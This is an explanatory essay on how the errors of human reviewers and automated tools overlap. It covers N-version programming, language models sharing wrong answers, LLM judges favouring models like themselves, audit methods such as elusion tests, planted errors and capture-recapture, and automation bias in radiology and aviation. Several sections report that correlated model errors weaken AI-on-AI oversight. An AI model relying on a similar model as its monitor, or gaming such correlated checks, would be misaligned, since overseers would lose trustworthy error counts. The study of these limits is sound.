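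Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have caused this on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the common faults, since all those Knight and Leveson first examined involved programs from both universities. In one of these faults, students forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor grasp of geometry, not to an unclear specification. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

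Another possible explanation is that debugging and testing had removed many one-off slips and left the mistakes that people tend to share. If so, errors that survive one check are more likely than average to survive the next. The experiment covered only one small program, and supporters of the method argued that better development practices could still make failures independent.

AI coding agents also make the same mistakes as one another on this task. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 programs that agents wrote in three programming languages from the original specification. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

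Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. Voting didn't help when two of the three programs shared a fault, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

### Language models

Many of the tools that check text and code are now language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes, using multiple-choice questions, where two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. On one set of questions, the study compared 71 models in pairs. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the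 time. On another set, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so we would expect models to agree on them more often than random choice predicts. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

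To separate shared mistakes from the agreement that comes with high accuracy, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure with the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For yes/no verdicts from reviewers with accuracies *a* and *b*, the expected agreement is

*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

The tool in the example is 94% accurate and the reviewer is 95% accurate, so if their mistakes were independent, both would be right or both would be wrong in 89.6% of cases. The measure, which unlike kappa shows how far their mistakes overlap, is 0.08 if they miss six errors together and 0.25 if they miss 15. For the reviewer who relied on visible flags, it is 0.94. A team can calculate it only if it already knows both accuracies.

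Goel and colleagues compared 130 models using a version of the measure that also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each answer. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. After adjusting for how hard the items were for weaker models, the correlation between leading models' errors was almost unchanged on one data set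 and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern, because models that all gave the right answer would all appear to be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the average error by only about 5%.

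Shared mistakes also limit what a team can gain by asking several models. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that in one text-labelling task, pairs of models shared 52% of their combined errors, whereas about 13% would be expected if their errors were unrelated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted.

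### A second model in place of a person

In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a model judged whether the problems reported by an AI code-review system were real. It judged none of the 178 problems reported by one version of the system to be false. A second model then reviewed 40 of the first model's verdicts from the study and agreed with all 40.

The agreement on 40 out of 40 verdicts is less reassuring than it would be if a person had done the second review. Kwon states that the reviewer was not human and that the result doesn't rule out errors common to both models. The sample was also small. Two models that disagreed on 7% of verdicts in general would still agree on all 40 about one time in 20.

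Kwon's other test is more convincing because the right answers were known in advance. Kwon altered 12 genuine claims to make them false and mixed them with 12 true ones. The first model rejected all 12 false claims and none of the true ones. But six of the false claims described the code as correct, so a model could have rejected them without reading the code.

Two models can also agree on something false. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied reviews of the files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. In one case, a person had confirmed that Java 21 was the latest version with long-term support. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, reviewing the same change separately, both said the latest was Java 25 and told the author to update the file.

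Yang and colleagues describe this as two model families inventing the same version. But Java 25 did receive long-term support in September 2025, so the claim may have been wrong only at the time of the change. That would help explain the agreement, since both models could have learned about the later release in training and failed to account for the date. A team that used one model to check the other would have counted this as a confirmed error in a correct file.

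### When people and tools make different mistakes

Most of this evidence compares people with people or models with models. Fewer studies show whether people and models find the same items hard. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), human annotators and two AI judges graded models' answers to riddles. When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was right, the annotators disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. People and models evidently found many of the same answers hard to grade, though this doesn't show that they made the same mistakes.

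In breast screening, there are signs that AI and radiologists miss different cancers. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined 15 cancers that an AI had missed and 11 that radiologists working without AI had missed. The cancers the AI missed were much smaller, with a median size of 9 mm compared with 21 mm. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) also found that the eight cancers their AI missed were smaller, averaging 10 mm, compared with 16 mm for the 15 that at least one radiologist missed.

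These samples are small, and van Winkel and colleagues included only cancers on which the AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. Their study can therefore show that the AI and radiologists have different weaknesses, but not how many cancers both miss.

People can add most when they know something the tool doesn't. In the reviews that Yang and colleagues studied, 25% of people's comments were about missing information, compared with 5% of the AI tools' comments. Only 3% of people's comments were about formatting and similar matters, compared with 19% of the tools'. The researchers also had three AI agents review the same changes with access to the whole project. Each agent found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The test counted only those concerns, so it doesn't measure how many problems the agents could find that people missed.

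A tool trained on people's verdicts adds less to human review because it may learn to pass the errors they passed. Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee different mistakes either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. Replacing the judge's verdicts with those of a second stage gained 10 points where their errors overlapped least and three where they overlapped most, though the study compared only six set-ups.

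A second reviewer who makes different mistakes is useful only if they don't make too many. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between the errors of leading models and those of weaker ones. But on the same data, a majority vote of 11 models from both groups was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### When the reference standard shares the tool's errors

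A blind reviewer's verdicts contain some mistakes, so they are an imperfect reference standard. A tool scored against them loses marks where only the reviewer is wrong and gains marks where both are wrong. For yes/no verdicts,

measured accuracy = true accuracy + share both get wrong − share only the reviewer gets wrong

The tool will therefore look more accurate than it is if it shares more than half of the reviewer's mistakes. In the shared-difficulty example, it shares only 16 of the reviewer's 50 mistakes (15 missed errors and one false alarm), so its measured accuracy is 92.2%, below its true accuracy of 94.0%.

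Suppose instead that the reviewer never marks a sound item but still misses the same 20 errors. The tool also misses 15 of those 20, so its measured accuracy rises to 95.0%. The effect on recall is larger. The tool flagged 65 of the 80 errors the reviewer found, so its measured recall is 81%, although it flagged only 70 of all 100 errors. If the tool's and reviewer's misses had been independent, the tool would have flagged 56 of the 80, and its measured recall would have matched its true recall of 70%.

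Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, scoring other models against its answers. Models less accurate than the judge tended to score too high, and more accurate ones too low. Scores were often most inflated for models from the judge's own company.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). This is a correlation, and the study did not test whether making a model less similar to the judge would lower its score.

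One remedy is to have an expert settle the cases where the tool and the reference standard disagree. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers did this for 46 texts that two leading models had labelled differently from human annotators. Many of the models' apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not know how often the annotators and models agreed on a wrong label, and those cases, if found, would have counted against the models.

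Correcting only the disagreements can make the tool look better than it is. In the shared-difficulty example, a perfect expert who settled all 78 disagreements would never see the 15 errors that both had missed or the one sound item that both had marked. The corrected reference standard would contain 86 supposed errors, of which the tool would have flagged 71. The tool's measured recall would be 83%, which is further from the true 70% than the 60% measured before the corrections.

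## How can the errors that both missed be counted?

A team can't tell from matching verdicts alone how many errors the reviewer and the automated flags both missed. It can do more checking, or it can make an assumption about how the two sides' mistakes are related and calculate the number from that. Making an assumption takes less work, but the usual ones don't hold when the flags have influenced the reviewer.

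### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to carefully check a random sample of the items that nobody marked and scale up the result. Lawyers do this when one side in a lawsuit has searched a large archive for the relevant documents it must hand over. The law firm Sidley describes the "null set" as the documents that matched no search term, plus those that reviewers read and judged irrelevant. An elusion test is a review of a random sample from that set.

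In a patent dispute, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two more relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. At that rate, the full set would contain about 490 missed documents. Because the sample turned up only two, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 1,800.

In the batch of 1,000 items, the tool leaves 900 unflagged, and 30 of these contain errors. A random sample of 300 unflagged items should contain about 10 of those errors. An auditor who finds 10 multiplies by three to estimate 30 missed errors, adds the 70 already confirmed among the flagged items, and estimates the tool's recall at 70 out of 100, or 70%. But by chance the sample could easily contain anywhere from 5 to 15 errors, which would change the estimated recall to between 82% and 61%.

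If the auditor finds no errors in a sample of *n* items, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. When a share *p* of the items contain errors, the chance of drawing *n* error-free ones in a row is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 therefore means the rate is probably below 1%. That could still be up to about nine errors in a pile of 900 items, or 5,900 documents in a null set the size of Deal Genius's.

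Audits need large samples when errors are rare. In the Norwegian mammograms, where about one unflagged exam in 520 contained a cancer, a sample of 300 would contain no cancer more than half the time. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives the need for large samples as one reason lawyers increasingly prefer elusion tests, which estimate the error rate in the discarded pile, to direct estimates of recall. That error rate is easier to estimate than recall, but it is also easier to misread.

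*Auditing the Judge* (2026) sets out how the two are related. Let *q* be the share of all items that contain errors, *r* the tool's recall and *b* the share of items it flags. Then

error rate among unflagged items = *q* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *b*)

For the batch, this is 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.90, or 3.3%. In another batch of 1,000 with only 10 errors, a tool could flag 100 items and catch none of the errors. The error rate among its unflagged items would be 10 in 900, or 1.1%, which is a third of the first batch's rate even though the tool is useless.

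ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already coded as relevant or irrelevant. In the batch, for example, a team that counted all 100 flags as real errors would overestimate recall as 100 out of 130, or 77%. In code and translation, a flagged item may also contain a second error that the tool did not mark, which a sample of unflagged items cannot reveal.

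Auditors can miss errors too, because an auditor reading 300 mostly sound items is searching for rare targets, just as the reviewer was. An auditor who caught two-thirds of the errors in the sample would estimate the tool's recall at 78% instead of 70%. It helps to give auditors more time or information than the reviewers had.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how states draw a random sample of households each month to audit SNAP, the US food benefits programme. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information about their circumstances. Chohlas-Wood also simulates an AI tool that flags possible mistakes in case files, and assumes that it can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned. A second person reading the same file would probably miss that income too, but an interview might uncover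 it.

To count the errors that both the tool and the reviewer missed, the auditor should sample the items that both passed. With the independent reviewer, these 847 items contain six errors, so a sample of 300 would include about two. With the reliant reviewer, 897 items contain 27 errors, so a sample of the same size would include about nine. The audit works equally well in both cases because it doesn't depend on why the tool and the reviewer agreed.

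### Planting known errors

A team can also put errors into the work and count how many the reviewer finds. To measure reliance on flags, it should add errors to some correct items, run the tool on them, and mix the ones whose errors the tool misses into the reviewer's normal work. Someone has to remove the altered items afterwards.

Suppose a team plants 50 such errors. The independent reviewer found 24 of the 30 real errors that the tool missed, so they should find about 40 of the planted ones. The reliant reviewer found three of the 30 and should find about five. These rates also give an estimate of how many real errors the tool missed:

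errors the tool missed = those the reviewer found / share of planted errors the reviewer found

This gives 24 / 0.80 = 30 for the independent reviewer and 3 / 0.10 = 30 for the reliant one. Both estimates are right, but only because the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted errors had been cruder, like the nonsense planted in the translation experiment, the reliant reviewer might have caught 30% of them, and the estimate would have been 3 / 0.30 = 10.

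Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray systems project stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto the images of usually 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

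Officers who found more of the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But officers caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues caution that an officer who finds 90% of projected threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones. Planted errors can therefore show which reviewers are better, or whether a team is improving, even when they understate how often reviewers miss real errors.

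Comparing individuals requires many planted errors. About 100 projected images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal when a score has consequences for someone's job, would have required 357 to 728 images per half-year, but the average officer saw 345.

Some of the projected images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 officers on images from a working system. In about one image in six, the threat was poorly aligned with the objects around it, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle in a tray of straight objects. This made threats easier to spot, but the researchers estimate that fixing it would have raised the miss rate at that airport only from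 11.7% to 12.8%. Realistic appearance may matter less than placement, because software puts the item in a random spot, while a person hiding a knife can choose a place where it is hard to see.

Planted errors can test automated tools as well as people. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 to find mistakes in published AI papers. It reported 316 mistakes in 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. Checking those reports couldn't show what the checker had missed, so the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of these. If real mistakes were equally hard to find, the 60 papers contained about 440, and the checker missed about 175 of them.

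That assumption is doubtful, because people can only plant the kinds of mistake they think of. Errors found in an earlier audit are better to plant, since a tool or reviewer has already missed them once.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small. In 1975 the mathematician George Pólya proposed the same calculation for proofreading, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Software engineers began using it for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

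Let *N* be the unknown number of errors. If one proofreader finds a share *p* of them and the other a share *s*, they find *pN* and *sN* errors. If they work independently and all the errors are equally hard to find, both will find about *psN*. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the shared finds gives

(*pN* × *sN*) / *psN* = *N*

Klazar proves that under these conditions the estimate is very likely to be close when the text contains many errors. If the conditions do not hold, a longer text does not fix the problem. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the batch, which always contains 100 errors.

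| | Tool finds | Reviewer finds | Both find | Estimated total | Errors both missed, estimated | Errors both missed, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent reviewer | 70 | 80 | 56 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Blind reviewer, shared difficulty | 70 | 80 | 65 | 86 | 1 | 15 |
| Blind reviewer, no misses coincide | 70 | 80 | 50 | 112 | 12 | 0 |
| Reliant reviewer | 70 | 73 | 70 | 73 | 0 | 27 |

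The reliant reviewer accepted every correct flag, so the shared finds are the same 70 as the tool's finds and the two cancel out, leaving 73, the reviewer's own total. Whenever a reviewer accepts all of a tool's correct flags, the formula implies that nothing is left to find, however many errors remain.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of drug users from overlapping official lists. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, point out that an agency often refers people to another agency, which then lists them too. These people have been "precaptured", so their presence on both lists can't be used to estimate how many people are on neither. Similarly, when a reviewer sees a flag and confirms it, the automated system has referred the error to the reviewer.

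More lists and more elaborate models don't necessarily solve this. Jones and colleagues looked at English records of people who used opiates or crack cocaine and were in treatment, on probation or under arrest for possession. The three lists included 192,551 people. Four models fitted the overlaps perfectly, so the data could not show which was right, but their estimates of the true total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

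Estimates also tend to be too low when people work separately, because obvious errors are on everyone's list. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the method on inspections of eight documents that each contained 15 to 29 known defects. They formed teams of different sizes from the real inspectors' results and compared several formulas. None met their standard, which allowed a typical error of 20% either way, with fewer than four inspectors, and a tool and one reviewer make only two. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates remaining faults, and improved it with a correction based on past experience.

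The lists must also contain only real errors, and the matches between them must be correct. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which used the method to count side effects of medicines, includes both among its conditions. In the batch, someone who used the marks without verifying them would calculate 100 × 110 / 57 and conclude that there were 193 errors.

After verification, if the estimated total is well above the number of errors found so far, there is good reason to keep looking, but an estimate close to that number is poor evidence that the work is finished.

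### Settling disagreements

An expert who settles only the disagreements never sees the errors that both sides missed, as in the shared-difficulty example. This problem gets worse the more closely the reviewer follows the tool, because the expert sees less of the reviewer's work. With a reliant reviewer, the expert would see only six items, side with the reviewer on all of them and leave 54 wrong verdicts in place.

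The expert therefore needs to check some of the items on which the two agree. With the reliant reviewer, the expert could check 100 of the 897 items that both passed and 50 of the 97 that both marked. The first sample should contain about three errors and the second about 14 false flags. Scaling each up to the size of its group gives about 27 missed errors and 27 false flags, which matches the true counts. Three errors are too few for a reliable estimate, so it would be better to spend more of the expert's time on the items that both passed.

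The expert should see the agreed and disputed items mixed together, without the human reviewer's verdict or the automated flag. Two matching verdicts may anchor the expert's judgment even more strongly than one.

### Correcting for selective checking

Doctors usually order a biopsy for patients whose scan looks suspicious, and rarely for anyone else. If researchers calculate the scan's sensitivity only from patients who had a biopsy, they leave out most of the cancers the scan missed. This is called verification bias, and it affects any team that mainly checks flagged items.

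Suppose an expert checks all 100 flagged items in the batch and a random 90 of the 900 unflagged ones. The expert confirms 70 errors among the flagged items and finds three among the unflagged ones. The tool has caught 70 of the 73 errors found, for an apparent recall of 96%. The biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983. In this simple case, it amounts to counting each unflagged error ten times, because the expert checked only a tenth of the unflagged items. That gives an estimated 30 missed errors and a recall of 70%.

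The correction assumes that the unflagged items the expert checked are typical of the rest. If colleagues had picked 90 suspicious-looking items for the expert to check, those might have contained 12 errors instead of three. The formula would scale those 12 up to 120 errors and put recall at 37%. If the expert had checked no unflagged items, there would be nothing to scale up, so no correction could estimate the tool's recall.

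*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) applies similar reasoning to work in which a language model scores every item and people score only some. The calculation starts from the model's scores and, for each item a person also scored, adds the difference between the two scores divided by the item's chance of being selected for human scoring. If those chances are correct, the average is valid even when the model predicts human scores poorly. But the method treats the human scores as the target. If people see the model's score first and settle close to it, the correction shrinks.

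Statisticians have also developed latent class models, which estimate accuracy without a reference standard. Two reviewers' yes/no verdicts sort the items into four groups, whose counts provide only three independent numbers once the total is known. But there are five unknowns: the share of items with errors, and each reviewer's recall and false-alarm rate. With a third reviewer, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. That is enough for a solution if all three reviewers make their mistakes independently, but it leaves no extra data to test whether they do. Allowing for some items being harder for every reviewer adds more unknowns, and models that fit equally well can then give very different estimates, as with the English drug users.

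### Blind annotation in CodeReviewBench

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compares AI code-review tools by whether developers act on their suggestions. A language model compares each tool's suggestions with the developer's later changes to identify which suggestions the developer followed. To check the model's answers, the researchers gave experts 125 suggestions and a list of the developer's changes, but hid those answers.

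The experts agreed with the model on 95 of the 111 suggestions for which they gave a definite answer (85.6%, kappa 0.71). They were uncertain about another 14. They never saw the model's verdicts, so those can't have produced the agreement. But the same model had compiled the list of changes, so the experts would usually have missed any change it missed. Zhang and colleagues state that the check covers only the matching step.

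In a second test, experts judged whether 150 of the tools' comments pointed to real problems, without seeing the model's verdict or a record of the developer's response. The researchers counted 91 of the comments (61%) as correct. Tools that did well on this measure also tended to do well on the automatic one, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools.

The experts could sometimes see that the developer had fixed the problem, though, because the code they read included changes made after the tool's review. They rated only 36 comments as fully accurate. The researchers added 55 that experts had called partly accurate because a later change had already dealt with the issue, for a total of 91. This adjustment is reasonable, but it means the developer's response helped decide more than half of the 91, and the automatic score measures that same response. Some of the correlation may come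 from this overlap.

Neither test involved searching the code for problems that the tools had not mentioned, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't estimate how many problems human reviewers find. They also acknowledge that their main measure excludes any problem that both the developer and the tool missed.

Their smaller test set shows how hard it is to fill that gap with expert lists. It contains 50 code changes in which experts have identified 136 problems. People have reviewed these changes several times, and each time they have found real problems that the previous pass missed, with no sign that the list is nearly complete. Comparing the tools' comments revealed 41 more concerns that were not on the list, each raised by at least three separate tools. Some of these are minor or may be shared mistakes, but others are real bugs.

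### What to report alongside agreement

The statement "a human reviewed the output" is true of both reviewers in the batch. To tell them apart, readers need to know what each reviewer could see, including any scores, explanations or draft verdicts, and whether they saw it before or after making their own judgement. Readers also need to know how the team chose the items, since the agreement figure depends on the sample.

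The most useful extra number is the reviewer's recall on unflagged errors, which is the share of the tool's missed errors that the reviewer found. Auditing items that both the reviewer and the tool passed makes it possible to estimate this share.

| | Independent reviewer | Reliant reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the reviewer saw | Items only | Items and flags |
| When the flags appeared | After the reviewer's verdicts | From the start |
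| Items in the comparison | All 1,000 | All 1,000 |
| Raw agreement with the tool | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| Audit sample | 300 of the 847 items both passed | 300 of the 897 items both passed |
| Errors found in the audit | 2 | 9 |
| Estimated errors both missed | 6 | 27 |
| Unflagged errors the reviewer found | 24 | 3 |
| Estimated recall on unflagged errors | 80% | 10% |

The recall estimates need a margin of error because they rest on few audited errors. The independent reviewer's true recall could be from about 55% to over 90%, and the reliant reviewer's from about 5% to 20%. Even these wide ranges distinguish the two reviewers. If nobody has checked a sample of unflagged items, the team should report this recall as unknown.

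## Does experience protect a reviewer?

A team that has never measured how many unflagged errors its reviewers find may give the work to its most experienced people. Two kinds of experience could help. Reviewers who know the subject well can recognise an error that the tool has not flagged, and those who know the tool well have learned how often it is wrong, and perhaps on which kinds of item.

Good experiences with a tool can make reviewers rely on it too much, and bad ones can make them distrust it. In the circuit-board experiment, people who had seen the robot work perfectly later missed more defects than those working alone. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, treated experience with mammograms and experience with software as separate variables. A senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues had been disappointed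 by older marking software and might distrust a new tool. Most studies record only a person's grade or years in the profession. Since senior people have often used such tools for longer, these studies can't easily separate the effects of professional experience from those of experience with the tools.

### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the breast looks, which helps decide the patient's next step. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

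| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Average correct out of the 12 with wrong suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, which makes the benefit of experience easy to overlook. If a tool were right on 95% of mammograms and radiologists responded as they did here, the least experienced would be right 77% of the time overall and the most experienced 80%.

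The fall from about 80% to 20% compares mammograms that had right suggestions with others that had wrong ones, so it doesn't isolate the harm from wrong suggestions. The right suggestions may have raised accuracy on the first group, and the second group may have been harder. The comparison between levels of experience is more reliable because all the radiologists read the same mammograms, though the most experienced might have done better on the 12 with wrong suggestions even without any suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far the radiologists followed suggestions that were too high. The inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

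Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. Each person read the same 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

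Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less in brain imaging. Without the AI, they rated the harmless spots as certainly not aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI's marks, they did so in seven. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. Among three qualified radiologists, "certainly not" ratings fell from 18 to 14, which was not a statistically significant change. Three specialists in brain imaging gave that rating 19 times both with and without the AI.

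The specialists' result is impressive because the study encouraged readers to trust the AI. The researchers first showed them five scans that the AI had marked correctly, and told them to look at its marks before the original images. But the result comes from only three people and ten scans. Even if experience protects a reader's judgement, it may not change what happens to the patient. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

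The trainees also gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the AI, while the more experienced groups found at least 94% either way. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit among ten trainees with three to 12 months of breast-imaging experience. Of the findings that experts rated suspicious, the trainees also rated 72% suspicious on their own and 82% when they reread the mammograms with AI. Nobody reread the mammograms without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. Even so, a department that kept such tools away from beginners to prevent commission errors would probably miss more disease.

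Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first decided whether each X-ray showed an injury or disease. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its yes-or-no verdict and stated confidence. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

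| | Students before AI | Students after AI | Qualified before AI | Qualified after AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 44.3% | 57.3% | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

The qualified radiographers gained slightly more than the students from correct advice and lost less than half as much from wrong advice. We would expect this if they were better at judging the advice, rather than just less willing to change their minds. However, the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant.

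The evidence is stronger that students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers. Students said the AI's verdict had changed their minds in 33% of cases, compared with 19% for radiographers. The two groups had started with nearly the same trust in AI, at 4.1 and 3.9 out of 5. But without help, the students were right only half the time, no better than chance, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers. Many participants in both groups also viewed the X-rays on their phones.

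### False flags and missing flags

These experiments mainly test commission errors. Expertise helps prevent these errors because the tool gives the expert something specific to judge. A specialist who recognizes a marked spot as an ordinary loop in a blood vessel can dismiss the mark. But if the AI doesn't mark an aneurysm, the specialist has to find it before that knowledge can help.

The specialists in the aneurysm experiment resisted the false marks, but they also spent 23% less time on each scan when they had the AI, averaging 118 seconds instead of 154. They may have missed nothing by reading faster, but many of the readers assumed that the software's makers had designed it to catch nearly every aneurysm, and few worried about what it might miss. Kim and colleagues had chosen the scans to test false alarms, so their results can't show whether faster reading would have made the specialists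 miss aneurysms that the AI hadn't marked.

A more recent experiment tested both kinds of mistake in the same people. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it.

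Readers who became better at clearing falsely marked cases also became much worse at finding unmarked cancers, so a team can't assume that people who reject false flags are checking the unflagged items properly. Eye-tracking on the missed cancers showed that readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and stayed on each point for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain the large drop in detection, so the readers may have noticed some of the cancers but decided not to report them. Ten readers are too few to show whether experience reduces the effect.

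Automated flags may reduce experts' accuracy more than beginners', because experts would have found more of the unflagged errors on their own. In the British breast-screening trial, the software's marks were associated with lower detection of the hardest cancers among the six best readers, but not among the weaker ones.

Suppose a beginner reviewing the batch of 1,000 would find six of the 30 unflagged errors without seeing the flags, but only three with the flags visible. An expert would find 24 without the flags and 15 with them. With the flags visible, the expert misses nine more errors and the beginner three more, though the expert still finds five times as many as the beginner. A team should prefer the expert, but if it plans around the expert's results without flags, it will overestimate how many errors the expert will catch with them.

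### Pilots and teachers

Airline pilots have years of training and are used to checking one instrument against another. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In their 1998 study of pilots of highly automated aircraft, the more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors, which means missing problems that the automation doesn't flag. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount both results in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

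One possible explanation is that the experienced pilots had spent more time with systems that rarely failed, so their habit of relying on automation grew along with their knowledge of flying. Attitude may also matter more than years of service, since pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

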